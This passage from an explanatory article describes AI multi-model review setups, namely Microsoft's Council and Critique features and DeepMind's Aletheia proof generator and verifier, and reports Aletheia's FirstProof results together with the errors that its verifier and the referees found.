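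In Council, GPT and Claude each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where the two agree, where they differ and what each contributes. The user sees both reports and the summary. The third model resembles an arbiter, except that the user resolves the disagreements.

This arrangement lets the user see disagreements that a single merged report might hide. It may also lead users to trust agreement between the models too much, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In the same announcement, Microsoft published scores for Critique but not for Council.

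Both features were still in limited release in late August 2026. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Critique as the default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's models, but says that users must belong to Frontier, an early-access programme, to use Council and the new features in the automatic mode. In March, Reuters' *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades, rolls out Copilot Cowork to early users* reported that Microsoft expected to let GPT review Claude's drafts in Critique as well, but the August instructions describe only Claude reviewing GPT's.

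### A verifier for mathematical proofs

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research mathematics. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes how a generator proposes a solution and a verifier examines it. A solution that the verifier judges correct becomes the output. One that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser and then back to the verifier. If the verifier finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. Aletheia can also search the literature and report that it has failed to solve a problem.

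All three of Aletheia's roles run on the same model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, so the verifier's work is a form of self-critique. Luong and Mirrokni compared Aletheia with Deep Think alone, which they gave increasing amounts of computing. On PhD-level exercises, Deep Think's best score was about 38 per cent, and Aletheia scored about 46 per cent. They say Aletheia can reason better with less computing. Few company reports include such a comparison, but the exercises are an internal Google test, and Aletheia's use of web search may account for part of the gap.

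*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Aletheia on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia solved four of the problems without human help. Google classifies all four solutions as below the level it calls publishable quality.

A test called FirstProof gives a clearer picture of the verifier's errors. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released ten problems from their own research and held back the solutions for about a week. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models. Mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, then assessed the answers:

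| Problems | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

The main result is six problems solved out of ten, but this counts the better of two answers to each problem. The team chose which answer to put forward and acknowledges using its own expertise, so people in effect acted as the arbiter. On their own, version A solved four problems and version B five, if the disputed answer counts.

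Every answer had passed Aletheia's verifier and then went through a final check, in which Deep Think acted as a journal referee. The final check rejected an answer to problem 3 as wrong. It classed version A's proof for problem 7 as fixable and revised it, but the revised proof still contained the critical flaw, which neither check caught. The proof applied a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without establishing that the shape met the rule's conditions. The FirstProof organisers had identified this fallacy in their comments on the problem, so it was probably an easy mistake to make.

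Problem 7 also used about ten times as much computation as anything the team had seen before, partly because Aletheia needed more exchanges to get a proof past the verifier. Repeated attempts make a verifier's approval less reliable on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs and 2 per cent of incorrect ones. If half of the generator's proofs are correct, about 98 per cent of accepted proofs are correct. If only one proof in fifty is correct and the generator keeps trying until one passes, the figure drops to about 48 per cent with the same verifier.

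The four blanks are useful because they save people from checking long and probably wrong proofs. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to give up on some problems because they expect many mathematicians to prefer fewer but more accurate answers.

Later mathematical systems have tried to check proofs more strictly. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) argues that agents such as Aletheia are prone to subtle logical gaps, particularly when they evaluate their own long proofs, and proposes breaking proofs into steps that a checker can examine separately. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. The second agent acts as an arbiter, a role that Aletheia lacks.

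*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which the FirstProof organisers ran in May and June 2026 without Aletheia. The organisers themselves ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses (programs that organise calls to publicly available models) on ten new problems. They recruited 30 expert referees, who did not know which system had written which solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

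Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on the models it uses, but at substantial cost. The referees often found that solutions explained the routine steps in detail and the hardest ones only briefly. Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them, even though the harnesses had tried to check the citations.
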